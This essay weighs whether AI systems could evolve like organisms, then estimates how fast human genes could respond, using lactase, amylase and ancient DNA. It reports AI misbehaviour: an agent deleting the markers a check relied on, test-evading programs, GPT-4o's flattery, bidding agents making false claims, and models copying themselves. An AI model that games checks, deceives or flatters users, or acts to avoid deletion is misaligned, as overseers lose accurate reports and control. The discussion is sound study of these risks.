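The evidence that programs can evolve to exploit each other comes partly from decades of experiments with evolving software. In Tierra, first run in 1990, the ecologist Thomas Ray put an 80-instruction program that could copy itself into a sealed virtual computer, where its descendants competed for memory and processing time. Random changes soon produced parasites only 45 instructions long. They had lost the instructions for copying and used their neighbours' instead, much as the bacterium *Buchnera* lost genes for substances that its aphid hosts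 supply. Some hosts evolved resistance, and others evolved ways to take over the parasites' processing time. Ray had not designed any of these relationships. Tierra is good evidence that exploitation can evolve once programs copy themselves freely, but it can't show how close commercial AI systems are to copying themselves that way.

The Darwin Gödel Machine, a system from 2025, is harder to classify. It keeps an archive of AI agents that write software, has a language model rewrite one of them, and tests the result. Boudry explains in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* that Müller and his co-authors think such systems are getting closer to an ecosystem. Boudry disagrees, because people chose the coding tests that determine which agents have offspring.

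People set those tests, but the tests haven't always selected the behaviour people wanted. In one experiment, developers tried to stop agents from falsely reporting that they had used a software tool. One agent got a perfect score by removing the markers that the developers' check relied on.

### Selection for escape

The three authors doubt that the history of farm animals is a good guide to AI. Breeders select for traits such as milk yield or coat colour, which don't help a cow escape, whereas AI developers select for intelligence, which might help a system deceive them. *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, a statement from Szathmáry's institute, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, adds that an AI would not need to be cleverer than people to harm them. The rabies virus, for example, has no brain but changes the behaviour of the mammals it infects.

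The statement also compares controls on AI to pesticides, which kill the susceptible insects and leave the resistant ones to breed. Any imperfect control over AI's reproduction would favour the systems that could get around it. The statement therefore calls for that control to be centralised and complete.

Boudry and Friederich considered whether AI might deceive the people selecting it, but thought the argument risked being circular, because an AI would have to be selfish already to have any reason to hide its selfishness. An older experiment suggests a way around this problem. In *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2020), Lehman, Clune and colleagues describe how the computer scientist Charles Ofria tried to stop a population of simple programs from evolving to copy themselves faster. He tested each new mutant in isolation and deleted any that copied faster than its parent.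 The programs evolved to recognise the test and stop copying while it lasted. Mutants that happened to look slow in the test but copied quickly elsewhere left more descendants, even though they had no aims to conceal.

Unlike AI models on the market, Ofria's programs reproduced on their own between tests. His experiment therefore supports the warning about imperfect control of an ecosystem more than it supports Hendrycks's account of the market.

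In the institute's statement, Szathmáry predicts that evolvable AI could "replace or at least dominate humans". It would compete with people for some of the resources both depend on. Neither replacement nor domination requires people to evolve into symbionts.

### The exchange in *PNAS*

Boudry published his long response online, and Quillette published a version for general readers, *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026). In July 2026 *PNAS* printed a condensed version as a comment, "Domesticated, not feral". He agrees that uncontrolled evolution would be dangerous, but thinks the three authors overstate how close it is.

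In the long version, he answers the point about intelligence with the example of chess programs, which have far surpassed the best human players and are no harder to control than they were decades ago. The example shows that skill alone doesn't produce a drive to escape. But a chess program's skill is useless outside chess, whereas a system that writes software and persuades people has abilities that would help it escape if it ever tried to.

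Müller and colleagues also object that no single breeder controls AI. Anyone can copy and alter a model released for download, and online platforms may favour systems that hold people's attention or get past safety filters. Boudry replies that thousands of farmers with different aims bred medieval dogs and crops, and that variety among breeders makes it less likely that every lineage will develop the same dangerous trait. He argues that an AI that hooks its users is like a cigarette because the harm comes from the people who profit from it.

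If some AI went feral, Boudry would expect an arms race like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software, with domesticated AI helping to hunt down feral AI. He notes that parasites rarely drive their hosts to extinction.

In *Reply to Boudry*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) appeal to the precautionary principle, which holds that scientific uncertainty is no reason to delay cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. They argue that testers can judge a complex AI only by its behaviour and so may miss rare failures. If a fault appears at random once in a million uses, a test of 10,000 uses has only about a 1% chance of revealing it, but a billion uses would produce about a thousand failures. Müller and colleagues also cite experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without being explicitly told to, though they acknowledge that this is not yet a consequence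 of evolution.

In a further response, *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry argues that precaution causes harm too, such as the deaths from air pollution that more nuclear power would have prevented. He accepts that testers will see only outward behaviour but points out that the same was true of dog breeders. He also denies that current AI deceives in the biological sense. A moth's misleading wing pattern evolved because moths that had it left more offspring, but he thinks a chatbot's future spread doesn't depend on whether it fools anyone.

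That last claim is too strong. Developers use people's ratings to train models, so a misleading answer that earns a high rating makes similar answers more likely in the next version. Boudry is right that this differs from what happens in a lineage of moths, since the company decides what happens to the ratings, but success at misleading people can still affect the traits of later models.

The two sides disagree less about policy than about the size of the danger. Boudry supports a ban on releasing self-replicating AI agents, one of the measures the three authors want. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, point out that regulators would first need a way to measure when a system is evolvable enough to need such controls.

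In his Open Forum essay *The evolution of AI* (2026), Brooks calls the original article's biological analysis "sound and comprehensive", but he is not convinced that a major transition has begun. AI systems are becoming more complex and working in teams, as living things did in earlier transitions, but he notes that such changes also happen on a smaller scale in ordinary evolution. He thinks a symbiosis in which humans and machines evolved together would definitely count as a major transition if it created a new kind of individual.

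### Traits that nobody chose

Companies still decide which commercial models to train, release and retire, so Boudry's description of the present is broadly correct. But two episodes at OpenAI show how customers and training methods can favour traits the company did not intend.

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days because it made the model flatter users excessively. The company later said that it had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that this weakened the signal that had been limiting flattery.

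Users' preferences make flattery by AI systems a lasting problem. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), Cheng, Lee and colleagues found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than people did. In experiments with 1,604 participants, flattering answers about personal conflicts left people more convinced that they were right and less willing to make peace. Yet participants rated those answers more highly and were more willing to use the model again. A company that followed its customers' ratings would therefore select for flattery, even if its staff disliked it.

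The other episode tested Hendrycks's prediction about charming systems. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Many users had grown attached to the old model and protested, and within days the company restored it for paying customers. It also made GPT-5 warmer in response to complaints, so the new model gained a trait that people had missed. OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, saying that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. Users' attachment had kept the model available for about six more months, but OpenAI still made the final decision.

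Competition can favour deception in a similar way. In *Evolving Deception*, Ying, Dai and colleagues (2026) had AI agents bid for contracts in 50 invented business situations. An AI client chose between bidders based on their claims, while an AI auditor given their true abilities counted the false claims. The six models tested made at least one false claim in 84% to 94% of single-round bids, even without explicit permission to deceive. The agents then reviewed what had happened and rewrote their strategies. When deception was allowed, one model, Qwen3-Max, raised its success rate from 12% to 56% after one revision, and it made false claims more often.

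This was learning rather than natural selection, because no agent left more copies of itself by winning. The client was also simulated and could not check references or sue. The experiment shows that models can find dishonest strategies that help them win such a contest, but it doesn't show dishonesty accumulating over generations.

*A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (Harris, 2026) models AI systems that design their own successors, which may look nothing like them, while people decide how much computing power each line of descent receives. In the model, a system's long-run success depends on how well its descendants do across many generations. A line that tripled its computing power in one generation and lost two-thirds of it in the next would be back where it started, while one that grew by 20% each generation would overtake it.

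Better systems do not necessarily take over in this model, because a successful program might design poor successors. Harris proves that the population will move towards the highest fitness it can reach if fitness has an upper limit and every program has at least some fixed minimum chance of producing a copy that goes on copying itself unchanged. If people allocate computing power partly by judgement, and deceiving them adds to a system's fitness on top of its real ability, selection favours both ability and deception.

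The model falls between Boudry's position and that of Müller and his co-authors. In it, people keep control of all the computing power and still breed systems that deceive them. Harris suggests rewarding systems for performance on objective tasks rather than for impressing human judges. That would help, but systems can get past automatic checks too, as the agent that removed the markers in the Darwin Gödel Machine did. The model leaves out communication between AI systems and their responses to people's behaviour, so it can't be used to estimate how likely the outcome is.

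On present evidence, people control which AI systems reproduce but have much less control over which traits spread with them. The traits that have spread by accident mostly help companies please and keep customers, and they do not yet favour changes to human bodies.

### Which symbiont scenarios would remain

If Boudry is right, and people keep control of AI's reproduction, machines will not develop a need of their own for human servants. People could still end up serving, through machines, the people who set the machines' goals, for example if a government used AI to control who had children or a company selected assistants that made its customers ever more dependent.

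Rainey's inherited devices would also remain possible, because they require only that people copy the software from parent to child. They would be an odd kind of domestication, however. People would do all the copying, but selection would be blind, because family size rather than anyone's preference would determine which assistants spread.

If Müller and his co-authors are right, AI could come to use people to spread itself. Systems that persuaded people to pay for computing power, protect them from deletion or install new copies would multiply, just as Tierra's parasites multiplied by using their neighbours' instructions. People would then be hosts in what could be a true symbiosis, probably a parasitic one. It would last only while human help required fewer resources than the alternatives, and the competition for resources that Szathmáry fears would push AI towards replacing people.

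Even then, AI systems would do nearly all the adapting. A system that could change within hours would evolve to exploit people as they already were, and the most effective systems would spread without humans having to evolve to be more useful to them. If human genes responded at all, selection might well favour resistance to exploitation, as Brooks suggested it could with social media.

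## How fast could human biology change?

How quickly human genes could respond to AI depends on how strongly selection acts and how long a generation lasts. Biologists can estimate the speed with one simple formula for traits that depend on many genes and another for a single gene variant. Ancient DNA lets them compare the results with real cases in which a technology changed human bodies.

### Traits that depend on many genes

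Height, temperament and most talents depend on thousands of gene variants, each with a tiny effect. Animal and plant breeders predict how such a trait will change with the breeder's equation:

response = heritability × selection differential

The selection differential is the gap between the parents' average for a trait and the whole population's average, counting each parent once per child. The response is how far the children's average moves from that population average. It is smaller than the differential because parents pass on their genes but not the luck and training that also made them unusual.

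This equation gives the estimate that a talent useful to machines would take 1,400 years to rise by one standard deviation. If heritability is 0.4 and parents average 0.05 standard deviations above the mean, the trait rises by 0.4 × 0.05, or 0.02 standard deviations, per generation. A rise of one standard deviation therefore takes 50 generations of 28 years.

If only the top fifth of the population for a trait reproduced, the parents would average 1.4 standard deviations above the mean. The trait would then rise by 0.56 standard deviations per generation, or about one standard deviation in two generations.

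Ordinary differences in family size cannot produce a differential nearly that large. Suppose people have two children on average, with a standard deviation of 1.4. Relative fitness, or family size divided by the average, then has a standard deviation of 0.7. The selection differential is this standard deviation times the correlation between the trait and family size, so a correlation of 0.07 gives the 0.05 used above. Even if family size depended only on the trait, the differential would be just 0.7.

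The equation assumes that genes explain why the trait and family size go together. If wealth instead gave people both better training with AI and more children, parents would be more skilled than average, but their children would inherit no extra genetic talent. The equation also assumes that the environment stays the same and that selection does not use up the genetic variation, so it is most reliable for a single generation, and a forecast for 50 generations is only a rough guide.

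### A single gene variant

For a single variant, the calculation is easier with odds than with percentages. A variant that makes up 1% of the copies of a gene has odds of 1 to 99. If each copy leaves about 5% more descendants than the alternative, the odds grow by about 5% per generation. The natural logarithm of the odds therefore rises by a steady amount, the variant's advantage *s*:

log-odds after *t* generations = starting log-odds + *s* × *t*

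The log-odds are about −4.6 at a frequency of 1% and zero at 50%. With an *s* of 0.05, going from 1% to 50% takes 4.6 ÷ 0.05, or about 92 generations, which is roughly 2,600 years. Going from 50% to 99% takes just as long.

A new mutation would take longer. One copy among the 16 billion carried by 8 billion people would need about 470 generations, or 13,000 years, to reach a frequency of 50%. About nine in ten such mutations would disappear by chance soon after they arose, despite their advantage.

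These figures assume a steady advantage, a large population, no migration, and random mating with respect to the variant. They also assume that a second copy helps as much as the first. Many published estimates of *s* give the advantage of carrying two copies. For those estimates, the log-odds rise by only half the published figure per generation.

### Milk and lactase

Most mammals stop making lactase, the enzyme that digests the milk sugar lactose, after infancy. Many people of European descent carry a variant that keeps the enzyme working in adulthood, a trait called lactase persistence. The variant spread after people began dairying, and this is one of the best-studied cases of a technology changing human genes.

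Richard Evershed and colleagues, in *Dairying, diseases and the evolution of lactase persistence in Europe* (2022), traced the history of milk use through nearly 7,000 animal-fat residues in ancient pottery from 554 sites. People in north-western Anatolia used milk in the seventh millennium BC, and early farmers carried dairying across much of Europe. The earliest known carrier of the main European variant for lactase persistence lived around 4700–4600 BC, but the variant did not reach appreciable frequencies until about 2000 BC, when people had been using milk for at least four thousand years. The formula predicts this slow start, because a variant that grows tenfold from 0.01% to 0.1% is still very rare.

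The lactase persistence variant later spread quickly. *Low Prevalence of Lactase Persistence in Bronze Age Europe* (Burger, Link and colleagues, 2020) reports on DNA from 14 people who died about 3,200 years ago, probably in a battle in the Tollense valley in northern Germany. The variant made up about 7% of their copies of the gene, compared with 75% in a modern sample of people with northern and western European ancestry. Over 130 generations, that increase averages about 0.03 in log-odds per generation. Burger and colleagues estimated an advantage of 6% for people with two copies.

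Other estimates are much lower. Evershed and colleagues put selection at 1.1–1.7% per generation across Europe and western Asia, and *The selection landscape and genetic legacy of ancient Eurasians* gives 1.9%. The Tollense sample included only 14 people, which may explain part of the difference. The true frequency could have been as high as about 24%, and a rise from there to 75% would require an advantage of only about 3.5%. Migration could also have contributed, since the modern sample comes from Utah and not from descendants of the people in the valley.

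Researchers also disagree about when selection for lactase persistence was strongest. Burger and colleagues think it continued strongly after the Bronze Age, whereas Colbran, Terhorst and Mathieson (2026), in *Global patterns of natural selection inferred using ancient DNA*, found that it weakened from about 100 generations ago. Lactase persistence had largely stopped rising by the late Middle Ages in at least one place. *Ancient DNA Analysis Reveals High Frequency of European Lactase Persistence Allele* reports that 72% of a German cemetery population had it by AD 1200, close to the figure for Germany and Austria today.

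The cause is disputed too. Evershed and colleagues tested the obvious explanation, that adults who could digest milk had more to eat, with a model in which selection was stronger wherever more of the pottery contained milk fat. This model explained the variant's spread no better than one with constant selection. They also looked at present-day data from UK Biobank, which holds genetic and health records from about 500,000 British volunteers. About 92% of the volunteers without lactase persistence drank ordinary cow's milk, and the variant had no meaningful effect on lifespan or number of children.

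"Dairying, diseases and the evolution of lactase persistence in Europe" proposes that milk was dangerous mainly in bad times to people without the gene variant for digesting lactose as adults. Diarrhoea from undigested lactose is a nuisance to a well-fed adult but can kill someone who is starving or already ill. If famine was the main reason the variant spread, a series of disasters mattered more than thousands of years of everyday milk drinking. Using swings in population size as a stand-in for famine made the genetic data 689 times more probable than assuming constant selection. Using the density of settlements as a stand-in for infectious disease made the data 284 times more probable. Neither measure records deaths from famine or infection, so the evidence is indirect. A model based on sunlight also explained the data better than one based on milk use, which gives some support to an older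 theory that milk made up for a lack of vitamin D.

In *Increased calorie gain from lactose digestion could contribute to selection*, Curtis (2023) accepts that most people without the variant can drink milk, but argues that people with it get considerably more energy from each cup because they can use the lactose. Extra calories would matter most in a famine, so this theory also fits the evidence about population swings. The pottery evidence counts against it only weakly, because residue shows that a pot once held milk but not how much each person drank.

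Dairying had different genetic effects in different places. According to *Why and when was lactase persistence selected for*, the variant has averaged 31% in Europe over the past 3,000 years but only 6% in Central Asia, where herders also rely on milk. The herders seem to have adapted through culture, for example by fermenting milk, which removes some of the lactose, and perhaps through their gut bacteria.

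### Starch and farming

Farming also made people's diets much richer in starch, which the enzyme amylase breaks down into sugars. People carry different numbers of copies of the gene for salivary amylase, and those with more copies tend to make more of the enzyme in their saliva.

In *Recurrent evolution and selection shape structural diversity at the amylase locus*, Bolognini, Halgren and colleagues (2024) compared 533 ancient genomes from Europe and western Asia with those of living people. They could confidently reconstruct the amylase region in 288 of the ancient genomes. The share of chromosomes with five or more amylase genes, instead of the ancestral three, rose from about 12% to 86% over the past 12,000 years. Its log-odds rose by about 0.009 per generation, less than a third of the rate for lactase in the Tollense comparison.

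Their methods give different dates for the selection. One puts the strongest selection between 12,000 and 9,000 years ago and finds almost none in recent times, while another dates the start of selection to only about 9,000 years ago. Farming reached Europe about 8,500 years ago, so farming there would not easily explain the earlier date. Bolognini and colleagues acknowledge that the ancient samples are few and unevenly spread.

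Farming may not be the whole explanation elsewhere either, since wild plants can also be starchy. *High-coverage ancient genomes reveal divergent population histories* reports about nine and ten copies of the salivary gene in two ancient individuals from Japan, and concludes that high copy numbers existed there before rice farming spread.

The gene's first duplication in humans happened more than 279,000 years ago, so people already differed in copy number when they began to farm. Selection could start at once because no new mutation was needed. Selection driven by AI could also start at once if it favoured a temperament that some people already have.

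Dogs, pigs, rats and mice also gained extra amylase genes as starch became a larger part of their diets. Living on another species' food supply can therefore change an animal's digestion without anyone breeding it for that purpose. But mice can breed at about two months old, so they can go through more than 150 generations in the time humans take for one.

### Surveys of ancient DNA

Lactase and amylase are well known partly because selection on them was unusually strong. The ancient-DNA survey by Akbari and colleagues better shows the usual pace. They found 479 places in the genome where selection had very probably pushed a variant steadily in one direction. The median advantage was 0.86% for people with two copies of the favored variant, so the log-odds of its frequency rose by about 0.0043 per generation.

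The table shows how long a variant would take to rise from 1% to 50% at each of these rates, with generations of 28 years.

| Case | Rise in log-odds per generation | Time from 1% to 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Illustration with *s* of 0.05 | 0.05 | 2,600 years |
| Lactase variant since the Tollense battle | 0.03 | 4,300 years |
| A variant that raises the risk of coeliac disease | 0.022 | 5,800 years |
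| Extra amylase genes | 0.009 | 14,000 years |
| Median variant in the survey by Akbari and colleagues | 0.0043 | 30,000 years |

The illustration is therefore faster than any real case in the table. Ordinary selection may be weaker than even the median, because surveys detect strong selection more easily than weak selection. Colbran and colleagues studied five regions of the world and had only about an even chance of detecting a 2% advantage in Europe, and less chance elsewhere.

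Akbari and colleagues also tracked polygenic scores like those used to screen embryos. The score for lighter skin rose by 1.8 standard deviations over 10,000 years, one of the strongest shifts they found. The score for body fat fell by about 1.0, and the score for intelligence test results rose by 0.74. Over 345 generations of 29 years each, the skin-colour score changed by an average of 0.005 standard deviations per generation, a quarter of the 0.02 in the worked example. This comparison is rough because the scores capture only part of the genetic differences between people.

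Directional selection explained only about 2% of the changes in the frequency of genetic variants. Migration, mixing between populations, chance and fluctuating selection accounted for nearly all the rest. A population can therefore change a great deal genetically over a few thousand years without becoming better adapted.

### Selection in living populations

Selection continues despite modern medicine because people still differ in how many children they have. Geneticists examined a polygenic score for years of schooling in 129,808 Icelanders born between 1910 and 1990. The average score fell by about 0.010 standard units per decade because people with higher scores tended to have fewer children. The underlying genetic tendency toward more schooling may have fallen two or three times as fast, since the score captures only part of it.

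The score falls by 0.010 per decade, or 0.028 per human generation, slightly faster than the trait changes in the worked example. At that rate, it would take a thousand years to fall by one standard unit. Akbari and colleagues found that a similar score rose by 0.63 over the previous 10,000 years in Europe and the Near East, so the modern trend is about 16 times as fast and in the opposite direction.

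It has also had little visible effect on schooling. Icelanders spent far longer in education at the end of the twentieth century than at the beginning, because the country built schools and changed its economy. The genetic change over those eight decades was about 0.08 standard units.

*Human Capital Mediates Natural Selection in Contemporary Humans* (Hugh-Jones and Abdellaoui, 2022) examined 33 polygenic scores in 409,629 members of UK Biobank. Several scores changed by about 5% of a standard deviation over 30 years of births, though emigration or differences in who volunteered could account for some of this. The volunteers are healthier and better educated than the British population, and reweighting the data to correct for that increased the estimates of selection by an average of 48%.

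People whose scores predicted higher earnings, more education and better health generally had fewer children. This pattern was strongest among people with low incomes and little education, and it reversed among women who became mothers later. Hugh-Jones and Abdellaoui's explanation is that better-paid people can afford more children but also give up more income by spending time with them, and the balance between these effects varies between groups.

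Selection can also differ between the sexes. *Natural selection on reproductive timing varies by education in twentieth-century Estonia* found that more education was linked to larger families in one sex and smaller families in the other. Men and women pass on nearly all the same genes, so such opposing effects partly cancel out.

These studies suggest a realistic way for AI to affect human heredity. If AI changed wages, working hours or the cost of childcare, it could change which genetic tendencies were associated with larger families. The effect could begin within one generation, but it could also reverse as soon as the labour market changed again. The process would not particularly favour people who were useful to machines.

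### Amoebae that came to need a bacterium

Dependence on a partner can evolve within a few years in organisms that reproduce quickly. In the 1960s the biologist Kwang Jeon noticed that rod-shaped bacteria had infected some of his laboratory amoebae. According to *The role of exploitation in the establishment of mutualistic microbial symbioses*, the infected amoebae were smaller, grew more slowly and coped worse with starvation, and the infection killed some of them. Jeon kept growing the infected amoebae without selecting for any particular outcome. Five years later the amoebae grew normally, although they contained just as many bacteria as before.

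By then the amoebae also needed the bacteria. Jeon moved the nuclei of infected amoebae into uninfected cells whose own nuclei he had removed. Most of these cells died unless he also added the bacteria, so the hosts had changed as well as the infection. Researchers later found that infected amoebae had stopped using one of their own genes for an essential enzyme and relied on the bacteria's version. Some of the dependence may therefore have come from switching off a gene rather than from a change in its DNA.

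If an amoeba divides every three days, five years is about 600 generations. Six hundred human generations would take about 17,000 years. The amoebae also inherited their bacteria at each division, whereas children mostly get their AI from a common supplier rather than from their parents.

Jeon's result was unusual even for single-celled organisms. *An Evolutionary Weakness* notes that many experimental pairings of protozoa and bacteria leave the host worse off, and that stable mutual dependence seems to be rare. The experiment shows that a harmful infection can quickly become necessary to its host, but not how often this happens.

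### Could the pressure from AI stay steady?

The table applies the 92 generations from the single-gene example to organisms and machines that reproduce at different speeds. The figure for AI assumes that a developer replaces its main model every three months.

| | Assumed time per generation | Time for 92 generations |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory amoeba | 3 days | 9 months |
| AI model | 3 months | 23 years |
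| Silver fox | 1 year | 92 years |
| Human | 28 years | 2,600 years |

At that pace, 112 models would succeed one another in one human generation, and 5,600 in the 1,400 years that the breeder's equation gives for a rise of one standard deviation. If Hendrycks is right that AI generations could one day pass in minutes, the gap would be far larger.

A fast-changing technology can still exert a steady selection pressure if the part that affects survival stays the same. People have changed almost everything about dairying since the seventh millennium BC, but milk still contains lactose, and the new kinds of wheat and rice that farmers have bred still contain starch. Writing has lasted about 5,000 years, and AI could last as long.

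Selection changed over time, even with lactose and starch in the diet. Akbari and colleagues found that a variant that greatly increases the risk of tuberculosis in people with two copies rose in frequency from almost zero to about 9% between 9,000 and 3,000 years ago, then fell to about 3%. This may have happened because different diseases were common in the two periods. They also concluded that selection must have changed at roughly two-thirds of the variants they identified, because those variants are too old to have been rising at the measured rate since they first appeared.

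Traits evolve much more slowly when the direction of change keeps reversing. Suppose AI moved a trait by 0.02 standard deviations every generation, with each move equally likely to be up or down. After 50 generations, the trait would typically be about 0.14 standard deviations from where it started, compared with one standard deviation if every move were in the same direction. The typical change would reach one standard deviation only after 2,500 generations, or 70,000 years.

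The tendency to follow an AI's recommendations is probably the trait most likely to face lasting selection, but that selection could reverse whenever an update changed the advice. A feature shared by every AI system could still exert steady pressure, though it might favour reluctance to use these systems, like the resistance to social media that Brooks suggested.

### Why breeding and gene editing are faster

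Under both formulas, human biology could change rapidly if someone controlled who reproduces. Restricting parenthood to the top fifth produces a selection differential 28 times as large as the 0.05 in the worked example. The differential is so large because coercion prevents everyone else from having children, whereas under ordinary selection most of them would have families only slightly smaller than average.

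A breeder can also keep applying the same test from one generation to the next. Two generations, or 56 years, might be enough to shift a heritable trait by one standard deviation, if the test measured that trait and people could not evade the rules.

Laboratory reproduction could shorten the process further. If technicians could make eggs and sperm from embryos, they could breed each new generation without waiting for the last to grow up. At six months per generation, 50 generations would take 25 years. Scientists cannot yet make human eggs and sperm this way.

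Gene editing avoids the limit because it needs neither existing variation nor many generations. But for a trait such as obedience, researchers would first have to learn which of the many genetic variants behind it to change.

Neither method can speed up childhood. An edited child would still take about twenty years to reach adulthood, and by then roughly 80 models would have replaced the one the child was meant to serve.
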